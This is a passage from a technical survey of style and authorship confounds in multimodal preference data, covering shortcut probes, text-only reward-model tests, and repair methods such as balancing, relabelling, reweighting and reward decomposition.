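| Judge with 16 frames and sound | 67.2 | 64.9 | 31.2 |

On the whole set, the probe with all 18 inputs scores one point lower than the judge with 12 frames and sound. The 95% intervals are 63.2 to 68.2 for the probe and 64.4 to 69.1 for the judge, so the data don't establish a difference. Most of the probe's score comes from generator identity.

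The judges don't get the generators' names, but a description's wording is usually enough to identify its generator. A classifier that used only words and two-word phrases identified the generator with 99.5% accuracy, compared with 14.3% for guessing. The generator is also closely linked to the label, since the generators' win rates range from 32% to 79%. A rule that always picks the generator with the higher win rate in the training parts agrees with the human label on 66% of pairs.

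Yang and colleagues shuffled the generator pairs relative to the labels and refitted the identity probe. Its score fell from 65.5 to 47.3, about what always answering "first" would get. They also kept the full probe fixed and swapped the two generator identities in each test pair. This reversed 45% of its decisions, while swapping the two lengths reversed 32%, so the full probe depends more on identity than on length. The swap does not show how the annotators made their choices.

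### Two slices of the same data

The length-matched slice contains the 310 pairs in which the two descriptions differ in length by less than 15% of the longer one. If the judges had relied mainly on length, they should do much worse on this slice, but they don't. The identity probe doesn't do much worse either, so matching the lengths leaves the authorship cue intact.

The slice also gives a cleaner comparison between text and video. Only the text judge was right on 38 of these pairs, and only the judge with 12 frames and sound was right on 37. The video therefore gave no detectable gain, though a test on 310 pairs could miss a small one.

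The counter-stereotypical slice contains the 552 pairs in which the human preferred the description from the generator with the lower win rate. A rule that always picks the generator with the higher win rate gets all of these wrong by construction. A judge that checked the descriptions against the video shouldn't be systematically wrong here, but the trained text judge picked the generator with the higher win rate in 79.7% of these pairs, and the trained judges with sound did so in 73.0% (12 frames) and 69.0% (16 frames).

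Some of this could come from bad labels, which are overrepresented in such a slice. Suppose 20% of all labels were wrong at random. The win-rate rule, which agrees with 66% of the labels, would then pick the truly better description in about 77% of pairs. In the counter-stereotypical slice, 45% of the labels would be wrong, so even a perfect judge would agree with only 55% of them. The trained judges agreed with just 20% to 31%, so noise on this scale doesn't explain their results.

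The judges with video did somewhat better on this slice than the text judge, which hints that the video helped them. But their scores on the whole set are nearly the same, so they must have lost about as much on the other pairs. A judge can also follow the usual winner less often without judging better. A version trained to write out its reasoning first followed the usual winner in only 59.4% of these pairs, but it scored just 59.7 on the whole set, against 67.0 for the same setup without the reasoning.

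A model may also follow the cue without training on these labels. Before training on EmoPrefer, Qwen2.5-Omni, the model behind the audio-visual judges, scored 64.3 and picked the usual winner in 64% of counter-stereotypical pairs. Either its style preferences match the annotators', or it detects some of the same real differences in quality.

This evidence doesn't fully support the paper's title. A generator that wins 79% of its comparisons may describe emotions better, and better models also write differently, so a successful identity probe can't establish whether style or quality explains the wins. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show that human preferences are inherently stylistic. When they trained a text model to ignore both length and win rates, its score fell to 50.5, but they note that this could also have removed real signals of quality.

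The cue is a problem for training under either explanation. Reward models often have to rank several responses from the same model, and learning to recognise good authors doesn't help with that, because all the responses have the same author.

The smaller, earlier release of EmoPrefer shows how slicing can fail. It has only two generators, and the length probe and the identity probe both score 79.7. Only one of its pairs is length-matched, so no analysis of that release can determine which of the two cues matters.

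### Training and testing without images

Length and authorship are two of many cues. A more general test is to give a model the full text of both responses without the image, so that it can find any cues in the text.

The usual version of this check gives an existing model the questions without the images. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) points out that this doesn't reveal which questions become answerable once a model has learned the regularities of that particular set. The paper proposes fitting a classifier to the non-visual part of the data, again by rotating through several parts. This gives every question a bias score, which designers can use to choose which questions to inspect. The paper is about benchmarks, but the argument is even stronger for preference pairs, because developers intend to train on them.

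Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, did this for three preference sets. They built reward models from InternVL2-8B, an open model from 2024, and kept its vision encoder frozen. No image appeared in both the training and the test part of a set. They then removed the images during training, during testing, or both:

| Training | Testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
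| With images | With images | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| Without images | Without images | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |
| Without images | With images | 86.2% | 99.8% | 84.0% |
| With images | Without images | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |

The row with no images measures how much of the label can be predicted from the text alone, which is nearly all of it in these sets. For POVID, the difference from the full reward model is two of 400 test pairs. The last row measures how much a model trained with images relies on them. Accuracy falls by 2.8 points on average, so these reward models had learned to predict preferences mostly from the text.

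Ratios of such accuracies need a correction for guessing. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) proposes

$$\rho_{\text{blind}} = \frac{a_{\text{blind}} - c}{a_{\text{image}} - c}$$

where $a_{\text{blind}}$ and $a_{\text{image}}$ are the accuracies without and with the image, and $c$ is the accuracy of guessing. On two benchmarks, a 3B model kept 83% and 85% of its accuracy without images. After the correction, the figures were 27% and 66%, so the benchmarks differ a lot in how much they depend on the image. For preference pairs, $c$ is 50%. The reward models trained with images keep 88% of their above-chance accuracy on VLFeedback without them, 98% on POVID and 93% on RLHF-V.

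Newer models can also answer many visual questions without the image. *Same Reward, Different Skills* reports that Gemma 3, from 2025, kept about three quarters of its accuracy on ordinary free-form questions from a reinforcement-learning set when the images were removed, and InternVL3-9B kept about half. These questions have known answers and are not preference pairs, so the results don't show whether a newer reward model would rely less on text.

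### Moving to another data set

A cue that works in one set may fail in another, so Li and colleagues also tested each reward model on the other two sets, with images throughout:

| Trained on | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 89.5% | 69.0% |
| POVID | 60.0% | 100.0% | 47.8% |
| RLHF-V | 67.5% | 75.0% | 87.0% |

Models average 91.4% accuracy on the set they were trained on and 68.1% on the others. The model trained on POVID labels every POVID test pair correctly but scores slightly below chance on RLHF-V.

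The text-only models must rely mostly on cues other than length. Li and colleagues found that the chosen response is the longer one in 31.5% of POVID's pairs and 67.8% of RLHF-V's. (The VaPR paper reports 24% for POVID, perhaps because it measures length differently.) If the models relied on length, one trained on POVID would fail on RLHF-V, and one trained on RLHF-V would fail on POVID. But the model trained on RLHF-V gets 75% of POVID's pairs right. When Li and colleagues balanced the test sets so that neither side was longer overall, the text-only models lost only a little accuracy.

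POVID's pairs may contain a remaining confound. When GPT-4V inserts errors into the rejected answers, it often adds details that the question didn't ask for, so a model can learn to reject answers with irrelevant description. In one constructed example, both responses were slightly modified, and the reward models with and without images both failed to score the right answer higher. This is only one case, but it fits the way POVID's rejected answers are made.

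The amount of data doesn't seem to explain the poor transfer. Training on 3,000 of VLFeedback's 79,000 instructions gave an average accuracy of 78.8% on the other two sets, compared with 79.3% for the full set. Training on the 16,000 POVID instructions gave 53.9%. The instruction counts slightly overstate the contrast, because each VLFeedback instruction comes with four responses and can supply up to six pairs.

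Accuracy can also drop on another data set for reasons other than text shortcuts. VLFeedback's labels partly reward helpfulness, while RLHF-V's reward the correction of false statements, so a model could learn one goal and still do badly on the other. To connect the drop to text shortcuts, Li and colleagues split each unfamiliar test set by whether the text-only model got the pair right. The model with images was on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs that the text-only model got wrong.

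Some of that large gap would appear even without text shortcuts. The two models start from the same weights and train on the same labels, so they will tend to fail on the same difficult or mislabelled pairs. A useful control would be to split the test set with a second model trained with images. Only the part of the gap that exceeds the control's gap would suggest text shortcuts.

### Wording or plausibility

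High text-only accuracy can come from implausible claims as well as from style. Any faithful rewording would keep those claims, such as the turquoise living room in VaPR.

Paraphrasing can show whether a text-only model identifies the preferred response from its wording or its claims. A developer can have one model rewrite both responses with the claims unchanged, as in HA-DPO, then train the text-only model again. If its accuracy falls close to 50%, it had relied on the wording. If its accuracy stays high, it can identify the preferred response from the claims themselves. Rewriting can introduce a new length cue, so the developer also needs to repeat the length counts.

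Plausibility is still a shortcut, but it needs a different fix, such as more pairs in which the unusual claim is true. It also makes 50% an unreasonable target for text-only accuracy. People's photos mostly show ordinary things, so some true claims will always be easier to guess than false ones.

### When a probe finds nothing

A probe can only rule out the cues it tests. On EmoPrefer, the length probe's score of 56.1 might have reassured someone who hadn't recorded which model wrote each description. A logistic regression with the length difference as its only input would also miss length biases that run in opposite directions for different types of prompt, because they cancel out. To detect them, the regression needs an interaction between prompt type and length difference.

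In an edited set like VaPR, generator identity predicts the label perfectly by design, because the original response is always chosen and the edited version always rejected. This is a problem only if the text reveals the editing, so the useful test is whether a classifier can tell edited responses from original ones.

Small imbalances are hard to detect, even though they can build up over several rounds of DPO. If a feature wins 51.7% of the pairs in which it differs, about 3,300 such pairs are needed for a 95% confidence interval around that figure to exclude 50%. A probe would probably miss the imbalance in a test set of a few hundred pairs.

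A clean set can also look confounded if the chosen response always comes first in the file. One version of the EmoPrefer judges, trained with the responses in only one order, scored 79.7 in one order and 30.9 in the other. Presenting every training pair in both orders, with the label switched to match, prevents this.

### An order for the checks

1. Remove exact duplicates, randomise the order of the two responses, and set aside test pairs whose images don't appear in the training part.
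2. Count how often the chosen response is longer, shorter or equally long, separately for each type of prompt and each range of lengths.
3. Fit a content-blind probe to length, formatting and generator identity. Fit it again with shuffled labels to find out what chance gives.
4. If authorship or editing predicts the label, train a classifier to recognise it from the text.
5. Train one reward model with images and one without, and compare their accuracies on the test pairs after correcting for guessing.
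6. If the model without images does well, paraphrase both responses in every pair and train it again, to separate wording from plausibility.
7. Test the model trained with images on pairs where length, authorship or the text-only model points to the wrong response, and have people recheck a sample of those labels.

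## Repairing pair sets that already exist

When a pair set fails these checks, the cleanest fix is to sample new responses, but developers then have to collect every label again. For MM-RLHF, that could mean another two months of work by more than 50 annotators. If developers have to keep the existing responses, they can drop pairs, correct labels or change how much each pair counts in training. They can also train the reward model to learn the confound as a separate score, then discard that score after training.

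### Balancing authors and lengths

In their audit of EmoPrefer, Yang and colleagues recommend balancing the winners within each combination of two generators. Suppose models A and B both answered the same 1,000 prompts, and people preferred A's answer 700 times. Always picking A then gives the right label in 70% of pairs. To balance the set, a developer keeps all 300 of B's wins and a random 300 of A's. This discards 400 pairs, but knowing which model wrote an answer no longer helps predict the label.

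If the stronger model wins a share $p$ of the pairs, balancing them so that each model wins half keeps a share $2(1-p)$. This leaves 60% of the pairs for $p = 0.7$, 20% for $p = 0.9$ and none for $p = 1$. So balancing can repair a mixed pool like VLFeedback's, but not the parts of IXC-2.5-Reward's data where one model wrote every rejected answer.

In a balanced set, checking the answers against the image still gives the right label wherever the annotators judged by accuracy. But a strength that all of A's answers share, such as always reading the signs in a photo, no longer predicts the label.

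Balancing each model's total wins isn't enough to remove the style confound. If model A beats model B in 70% of their pairs and loses to model C in 70% of theirs, A may win half of its comparisons overall, but a model trained on these pairs can still predict most of the labels by recognising which model wrote each response.

Length needs the same treatment, because balancing the authors can leave a length cue behind. Suppose A's answer is the longer one in 800 of the 1,000 pairs:

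| | A wins | B wins | Pairs kept if each row is balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's answer is longer | 600 | 200 | 400 |
| B's answer is longer | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 600 |

If the developer balances only the totals, the longer answer is still preferred in about 60% of the remaining pairs. Balancing each row separately lowers this to 50% and, in this example, discards no additional pairs.

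Yang and colleagues recommend strict length control, which discards more pairs. Only 310 of EmoPrefer's 1,625 usable pairs have descriptions within 15% of each other in length, and balancing authorship as well would leave roughly 220. Balancing authorship alone would keep at most about 1,100. A compromise that discards fewer pairs than strict length control is to group pairs by which description is longer, and by roughly how much, then balance wins within each group. Very small groups also waste pairs, however. Balancing a group of 10 pairs from two equally good generators discards about 2.5 pairs on average, because chance alone makes the wins uneven.

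Balancing also concentrates labelling errors. Suppose 10% of the labels in the example are wrong at random, so that A's answer was really better in 750 pairs. Then 75 of B's 300 wins are mistakes, compared with 25 of A's 700. The balanced set keeps all 75 and about 11 of the 25, which raises the error rate from 10% to 14%. The audit also recommends having several people label each pair, and this is a good reason to do so. If that is too expensive for the whole set, the upsets are the best pairs to choose for extra labels.

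A developer can also keep every pair and count each of B's wins 2.33 times. This gives the statistical precision of about 840 equally weighted pairs instead of 600, but it also gives extra weight to the pairs in which B was mistakenly labeled the winner. Yang and colleagues didn't train a judge on a balanced version of EmoPrefer, so it is unknown how much balancing would improve one.

For models that read both responses at once, the order of the responses is another cue to balance. *Beyond Reward Scoring* (Zou, Hong and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of Qwen3-VL, a Generator and a Critic, on 39,369 existing preference pairs. Both copies judge every pair in both orders. A right judgement scores 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, with a bonus only if the model is right in both orders. A model that always picks the first response therefore scores zero on each pair, because it is right in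 one order and wrong in the other.

When the Generator's judgement and the Critic's revised one both match the human label, the Generator writes an improved version of the preferred response. The Critic then compares the old and new versions, unlabelled and in random order, which Zou and colleagues intend to reduce bias from position and source identity. The random order should reduce position bias, but removing the labels only partly hides the source. The Critic may still recognise the Generator's prose, just as a simple classifier could identify EmoPrefer's generators from their wording. The Critic doesn't train on these comparisons, so it can't learn an authorship cue from them, but the Generator does train on the verdicts and could learn whatever style the Critic favours. The trained Generators' average score across eight benchmarks was 2.4 to 3.5 points higher than that of their starting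 models. The ablations vary other parts of the method, so the effect of the ordering is unclear.

### Correcting the labels

Balancing leaves wrong labels in place. For DT2IT-MRM, Zhang and colleagues tried to correct them in five public sets, including VLFeedback, POVID and MM-RLHF, with a loop that alternates between cleaning data and training a reward model:

1. Several reward models score each pair in a public set. Their combined vote gives a preference strength, which is negative if they favour the rejected response. The pipeline flips the labels of the half of the negative pairs with the lowest strengths.
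2. The project's own reward model, trained on the data from its pipeline, scores every pair. Pairs whose label it agrees with stay in the set.
3. Several multimodal models judge the remaining pairs, each in both orders. The majority decides the label, and ties drop out.
4. A new reward model trains on the cleaned pairs and the earlier data together. It then repeats steps 2 and 3 on this whole collection, and another reward model trains on the result.

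The loop ran twice, with three public sets in the first iteration and two more in the second:

| Training data | Pairs | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF-RewardBench | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own data only | 470,000 | 79.1% | 79.3% | 84.7% | 79.4% |
| Own data + uncurated sets | 942,000 | 77.9% | 74.2% | 92.9% | 75.5% |
| After two iterations | 929,000 | 83.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% | 80.5% |

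Adding the public sets after curation raised the score by 5 points over adding them as they were, but by only 1.1 points over leaving them out, even though they almost doubled the amount of data. The curated collection is just 1% smaller than the uncurated one, so most of the improvement probably comes from changed labels rather than discarded pairs.

The uncurated mix did best on MM-RLHF-RewardBench, which comes from the same project as one of the added sets. The reward model may have learned patterns from that set that help only on this benchmark, although the lead over the curated version is only six pairs out of 170.

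Filtering pairs with a biased reward model can preserve the bias in the data, and can even introduce it into balanced data. For example, suppose a dataset has 1,000 correctly labelled pairs of one bulleted and one plain response, with 500 wins for each style. If the reward model scores bulleted responses too highly, its rankings might match 95% of the labels that favour bullets and 75% of the others. Keeping only the matching pairs would leave 475 bulleted wins and 375 plain ones, so bullets would win 56% of the remaining pairs.

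DT2IT-MRM sends the disputed pairs to other models instead. If those models weren't biased toward bullets and judged correctly, they would restore the balance. If they overturned 40% of the disputed pairs that the plain response had won and 10% of those that the bulleted response had won, bulleted responses would end up winning 55% of the pairs. Judging each pair in both orders doesn't remove this bias, because it only removes order bias.

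Wrong labels are harder to fix when the filter shares the bias that produced them. If GPT-4V preferred a long, inaccurate answer in VLFeedback and the filter model also favours long answers, the pair passes step 2 and no other model checks it. The DT2IT-MRM filter should rely less on authorship than the labels it is checking, because it first learned from pairs in which one model usually wrote both responses. But Zhang and colleagues report only benchmark accuracy and do not test for style cues. Running a content-blind probe on the data before and after curation would show whether the filter had weakened or strengthened the confound. Developers could also have a random sample of the approved pairs relabelled to estimate how many shared mistakes got through.

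### Giving more weight to pairs that need the image

Changing the weights keeps every pair and its label but reduces the influence of pairs that a model can solve by a shortcut. Li and colleagues, who found that text alone predicts most of the labels in VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V, train two reward models side by side from the same starting weights. One gets the images and the other doesn't. The weight of a pair is

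$$w = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{image}}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}}$ are the two models' losses on that pair. The model with images trains on its ordinary loss multiplied by $w$, and the program treats $w$ as a constant when it computes the gradient. After training, the developer discards the text-only model.

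Suppose the model with images assigns the right answer about the four planes a reward 1 higher than the rejected answer's, for a loss of 0.31. If the text-only model assigns both answers the same reward, its loss is 0.69 and the pair gets a weight of 0.69. If the rejected answer's style marks it as wrong, the text-only model might favor the right answer by 3, for a loss of 0.05, which lowers the weight to 0.13. The pair without the style cue then counts about five times as much as the pair with it.

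The weight depends on how the two models compare, so a pair that is equally easy for both still gets 0.5. The rule therefore slows shortcut learning but doesn't prevent it. It also applies to any cue in the text, including legitimate ones. For example, an answer that ignores the question is worse whatever the photo shows, and a text-only model can detect that.

Reweighting doesn't change the data, yet with InternVL2-8B it raised average accuracy on the sets a model hadn't trained on from 68.1% to 78.5%. Accuracy on the set it had trained on fell only from 91.4% to 90.2%. The 2B and 4B versions gained 6.4 and 6.8 points on sets they hadn't trained on.

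Li and colleagues also used the reward models to pick the best of 64 answers from InternVL2-8B, and GPT-4o graded the picks. Without this selection, InternVL2-8B scored 43.4 on MM-Vet, a benchmark of open-ended visual questions. Selection with an ordinary reward model trained on RLHF-V lowered the score to 39.9, while selection with the reweighted version raised it to 44.5. Reweighting improved the picks for all three training sets and on all three benchmarks, though some gains were small.

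According to Li and colleagues, the text-only helper model could be replaced with a different one to target other shortcuts. For style confounds, a natural choice would be a probe given only length and generator identity. This would lower the weights of pairs whose labels these features predict, without also penalising pairs in which the text reveals a real error.

### Weighting by difficulty

Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *DA-DPO*, start from a related observation, that DPO soon overfits to pairs that are easy to tell apart. Their method estimates how easy each pair is before training, using two existing models. CLIP measures how much better the chosen response matches the image than the rejected one does, and LLaVA 1.5 7B measures how much more probable it is. The program converts each gap to a number between 0 and 1 according to where it falls in the whole set, giving $\hat{c}$ and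 $\hat{m}$. A multiplier for $\beta$ combines them:

$$\hat{\beta} = 1 + a\,\hat{c} + (1-a)\,\hat{m}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat{\beta}\,\beta\,(h_w - h_l)\big)$$

Here $a$ depends on how often each model ranks the chosen response higher, so the more accurate model gets more weight. With $\beta = 0.2$, training uses an effective $\beta$ near 0.2 for the hardest pairs and near 0.4 for the easiest.

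The gradient at the start of training is proportional to $\beta$, so easy pairs, which have the larger $\beta$, start with twice the gradient of hard pairs. But a larger $\beta$ also makes the gradient shrink faster as the model learns the pair. The two gradients are equal once $h_w - h_l$ reaches about 4.4, and by the time it reaches 20, the easy pair's gradient is about 27 times smaller. Which effect dominates depends on how far training goes. The MM-RLHF project also raised $\beta$ for pairs with a clear winner, but with the opposite aim of learning more from them.

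Qiu and colleagues trained LLaVA 1.5 7B on 180,000 existing pairs whose rejected answers came from weakened images or inserted errors. GQA and SEED-Bench are general tests of visual question answering:

| | AMBER: responses with a hallucination | AMBER: Cover | GQA | SEED-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 36.4% | 51.0% | 62.0% | 66.1% |
| DPO | 35.7% | 58.4% | 45.3% | 57.8% |
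| DA-DPO | 28.0% | 57.4% | 59.8% | 64.8% |

DA-DPO reduced hallucination and avoided most of the damage to general ability. The DPO row comes from a model released by the data set's developers, so other training differences may contribute to the gap. With the 13B version of LLaVA, the gap in hallucination was larger, with 45.7% for DPO and 32.2% for DA-DPO. Removing the easiest 10%, 25% or 50% of the pairs gave scores of 50% to 52% on SEED-Bench, much worse than reweighting.

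DA-DPO doesn't target style, and it could weaken or strengthen a style confound. The LLaVA gap uses the total log-probability of each response, so a pair with a short chosen response and a long rejected one looks easy. If shorter responses usually win, DA-DPO limits how much the model learns from many of the pairs that teach it to write shorter ones. If longer responses usually win, many of the pairs that teach the model to write longer ones look hard, and DA-DPO gives them more influence.

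Hard pairs also include mislabelled ones. When Qiu and colleagues trained separate models on four groups of pairs, sorted by difficulty, training on the hardest group didn't consistently give the best results. They attribute this to noise, such as "rejected" answers that were correct.

### Giving less weight to suspicious labels

If some pairs are hard because their labels are wrong, it can make sense to give them less weight. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Noise-Aware Preference Optimization*, replace the DPO loss with

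$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1 - s^{q}}{q}, \qquad s = \sigma\big(\beta\,(h_w - h_l)\big)$$

where $s$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to the label, and $q$ sets how sceptical the loss is. As $q$ approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary DPO loss. Differentiating it shows that the push from each pair is the DPO push multiplied by $s^q$. For a pair with $s = 0.1$, the strength is 0.9 under DPO but only 0.09 with $q = 1$, so labels that the model strongly disagrees with hardly affect it.

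The method, NaPO, sets $q$ during training:

$$q = 1 - \sigma(\alpha\,\psi)$$

Here $\psi$ is the average reward lead of the chosen responses over the rejected ones in the current batch, and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor. A small lead suggests noisy labels and gives a larger $q$. Zhang and colleagues based this rule on 100 hand-checked examples, in which noisy pairs tended to have smaller leads.

The experiment goes beyond repairing the original set because it adds new rejected answers to RLAIF-V's pairs. The loss was applied to these new answers, while the original pairs kept the ordinary DPO loss. LLaVA 1.5 7B wrote one new answer with the image masked and another with the question masked. Some of these answers are correct by luck, so labeling them as rejected introduces noise.

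On VLind-Bench, which tests whether a model relies on prior knowledge instead of the image, the language-prior score rose from 25.4 with DPO on the original pairs to 44.0 with the full method. The response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell from 32.0% to 25.7%. DPO on the same expanded data gave 32.2 on VLind-Bench and 29.0% on Object HalBench, so both the extra answers and the new loss contributed. The 13B model's language-prior score rose much less, from 21.2 to 25.1.

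A loss designed for random noise can make a style confound worse. Suppose shorter answers win most pairs and the model has already learned to prefer them. A correctly labelled pair with a longer winner then looks like a mistake, with $s = 0.2$ for instance. With $q = 0.5$, its push falls from 0.8 to 0.36. Such pairs could correct the model's preference for short answers, and the method by Li and colleagues is designed to give them more weight. The loss alone can't distinguish a useful counterexample from a wrong label, so it is worth having people check a sample of these pairs before choosing either method.

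### Separating style from content in the reward

ODIN, a method from 2024, leaves the weights alone and splits the reward into a score for length and a score for quality. In the EmoPrefer audit, Yang and colleagues adapted it to see how much of the labels a model could still predict after they removed the style cues. Their reward model has three outputs, called heads, which share one network and add up to the total reward:

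$$r = r_C + r_L + r_G$$

The heads are meant to capture content ($r_C$), length ($r_L$) and the generator's usual success ($r_G$). The total reward trains on the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, with an extra term that steers each kind of information to its own head:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{split}} = \big|\text{corr}(r_C, n)\big| - \text{corr}(r_L, n) + \big|\text{corr}(r_C, v)\big| - \text{corr}(r_G, v)$$

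Here $\text{corr}$ is the correlation within a batch, $n$ is the length of a description, and $v$ is the win rate of the generator that wrote it. The loss falls when the content head's scores are uncorrelated with length and win rate, and the other two heads' scores correlate strongly with them. Another term keeps the heads' weights from overlapping. At test time, only the content head scores the descriptions.

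The method removed the cues as intended. In a text-only model, the content head's correlations with length and win rate fell below 0.1, and it rated the usual winner higher in 48% of the pairs where the human had preferred the other description. But it scored 50.5 on the whole set, close to chance, while the same model without the extra term scored 61.3.

The labels may contain little information about content, since each pair had a single annotator and judging emotions is subjective. The text-only result is only weak evidence for this, because a model without the video can't check a description against the clip. Its content head would score near chance even if the labels depended entirely on what happens in the video.

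The version with video frames and sound is more informative, but it also has problems. Its content head scored 46.2 and picked the usual winner in only 42.4% of the pairs where the human picked the other option, so it had begun to show a bias against the stronger generators. Without the extra term, this model scored 58.2, well below the 66.8 of the judge that compares both descriptions at once, so it may have been too weak to find whatever content signal there was.

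Alternatively, the method may have removed real quality along with style. If a generator wins often because its descriptions are more accurate, then accuracy correlates with its win rate, and the loss penalises the content head for measuring accuracy.

However, this needn't destroy the whole signal. Suppose 80% of generator A's descriptions are accurate and 50% of B's are. A head that gives 1 point to each accurate description would correlate with authorship, but subtracting 0.3 points from everything A writes removes the correlation. When only one of the two descriptions is accurate, the adjusted head still picks it, because it scores 0.7 against 0 if it is A's and 1 against −0.3 if it is B's. The adjustment removes whatever all of a generator's descriptions have in common, such as always mentioning tone of voice. So if the annotators judged by accuracy, a model that could check descriptions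 against the video should have stayed above chance. Having several people relabel a sample would help locate the problem. If they agreed with each other on pairs where the content head fails, the labels would contain a signal that the model missed or the method removed.

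## What comparisons between construction methods show

Most of the evidence for a construction method comes from its developers, who compare their model with an untrained one or with plain DPO. Someone choosing a method also needs to know how the methods compare with each other, and whether better control of style explains the differences. Several papers test methods side by side, but most compare finished models that differ in much more than style.

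### VaPR against five earlier methods

Wadhawan and colleagues compared VaPR with models that other teams had trained from LLaVA 1.5 7B and released. They used the same test settings for every model:

| Preference data | LLaVA-Bench | ConTextual | MM-Vet | POPE (F1) | NaturalBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8 | 16.8 | 30.9 | 85.9 | 12.7 |
| HA-DPO | 69.8 | 14.2 | 30.9 | 83.5 | 13.5 |
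| POVID | 70.1 | 18.6 | 31.8 | 86.0 | 13.1 |
| SIMA | 66.4 | 18.0 | 31.4 | 85.8 | 12.6 |
| RLAIF-V | 73.1 | 14.1 | 29.3 | 78.9 | 12.9 |
| CSR | 69.5 | 15.8 | 30.6 | 86.2 | 13.4 |
| VaPR | 76.2 | 20.6 | 32.9 | 85.4 | 14.5 |

LLaVA-Bench, ConTextual and MM-Vet have open-ended questions, and those in ConTextual are about images that contain text. NaturalBench is an adversarial test that combines two questions with two similar photos, chosen so that each question has a different answer for each photo. The NaturalBench scores appear to be the share of these sets in which a model gets all four answers right.

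VaPR did best on four of these five benchmarks, and on eight of ten in the full comparison across model sizes. Wadhawan and colleagues repeatedly resampled half of each benchmark's questions to check whether the gains were reliable. VaPR's gains over the untrained 7B model passed this check on six benchmarks, while none of the five earlier methods passed it on any. The check accounts for chance in the choice of questions but not in training, since there is only one model per method.

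The comparison uses the same starting model and tests, but little else is held constant. VaPR's model made five passes over 30,000 pairs, while RLAIF-V's trained on fresh pairs in each of four rounds. The prompts, the kinds of error and the source of the labels also differ. GPT-4 grades the three open-ended benchmarks, which account for almost two thirds of VaPR's average gain on LLaVA 1.5 7B. Some of that gain could therefore come from GPT-4 scoring answers higher for their style.

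A smaller experiment in the same paper removes some of these differences. Wadhawan and colleagues trained models themselves on POVID's 17,000 pairs, on 10,000 VaPR pairs, and on pairs made with SIMA's method from the same 10,000 prompts. All runs had the same number of steps and the same settings:

| Preference data | LLaVA 1.5 7B: LLaVA-Bench | LLaVA 1.5 7B: NaturalBench | Qwen2-VL-7B: LLaVA-Bench | Qwen2-VL-7B: NaturalBench |
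|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8 | 12.7 | 92.5 | 30.8 |
| SIMA's method | 68.5 | 12.9 | 90.1 | 30.5 |
| POVID | 67.2 | 13.2 | 90.9 | 31.1 |
| VaPR | 74.4 | 14.0 | 93.6 | 32.0 |

VaPR still scored higher than the other methods when trained on a third of its data. When retrained with a different recipe, POVID scored 2.9 points lower on LLaVA-Bench than its released model, so the training recipe alone can change results by that much.

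The comparison between VaPR and POVID comes closest to a test of style, because in both datasets the chosen answers come from LLaVA's fine-tuning data and an OpenAI model edits them into wrong ones. VaPR's edits are much smaller, but its prompts and errors also differ from POVID's, so VaPR's lead could come from better coverage.

The comparison with SIMA holds the prompts constant, but style is unlikely to explain VaPR's lead, because the same model writes both answers in each SIMA pair. SIMA's duplicate pairs and self-judged labels are more likely causes.

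### Smaller gains on stronger models

VaPR's average gain falls with each newer family of starting models. Wadhawan and colleagues average the percentage improvement on each of the ten benchmarks, which gives extra weight to benchmarks with low starting scores. The last column instead averages the differences in their published scores:

| Starting models | Average relative gain | Average gain in points |
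|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 (7B and 13B) | 6.5% | 2.2 |
| Qwen2-VL (2B and 7B) | 4.0% | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (3B and 7B) | 1.5% | 0.6 |

The newer models start from higher scores, so the same gain in points is a smaller percentage gain. This explains part of the drop in gains from LLaVA to Qwen2-VL, but not the drop to Qwen2.5-VL, which is just as steep in points. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had little room to improve on LLaVA-Bench because it started at 101.4, and a score of 100 means that a model's answers are graded as highly as the reference answers.

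Wadhawan and colleagues think stronger models need more data before preference training changes them much, and their scaling test supports this. With 3,000 preference pairs, LLaVA 1.5 7B gained about 3% on average, while neither Qwen2.5-VL model gained anything. Both Qwen2.5-VL models were still improving between 10,000 and 30,000 pairs.

The chosen answers may also be a poor match for newer models. They come from LLaVA's fine-tuning data, so they resemble LLaVA's writing more than Qwen's. When Wadhawan and colleagues trained models only to imitate VaPR's chosen answers, LLaVA 1.5 7B's LLaVA-Bench score changed little, from 64.8 to 64.0, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B's fell from 101.4 to 80.2. The researchers suggest that Qwen overfitted to a small data set. The drop could also mean that these 2023 answers are worse than what Qwen2.5-VL writes by itself. That would limit the gains from DPO too, since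 *What Matters in Data for DPO?* found that the quality of the chosen responses matters most.

The inserted errors may also be too easy. Counting questions are the largest category in VaPR. LLaVA 1.5 7B's counting accuracy on CV-Bench, a test of visual reasoning, rose from 54.3% to 57.2%, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rose only from 68.5% to 69.2%, and Qwen2-VL-7B's fell slightly. If a newer model rarely confuses four planes with six, it will learn little from a pair that corrects this mistake. However, LLaVA 1.5 13B hardly improved at counting either, so this can't be the whole explanation.

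VaPR's gain combines the effects of matched style, new prompts, new errors and reference answers. Any of these could have become less useful, so the decline doesn't show that style confounds matter less for newer models.

### Why RLAIF-V wins in one paper and VaPR in another

In their main results, Yu and colleagues report that their RLAIF-V model did far better than HA-DPO and POVID on Object HalBench. In tests by Wadhawan and colleagues, RLAIF-V had the lowest POPE score of the six methods. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) help reconcile these results in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*. They promote their own method, SENTINEL, but have no obvious stake in how the three older methods rank. Their table includes HallusionBench, which tests models on visual illusions and on questions where prior knowledge can mislead.

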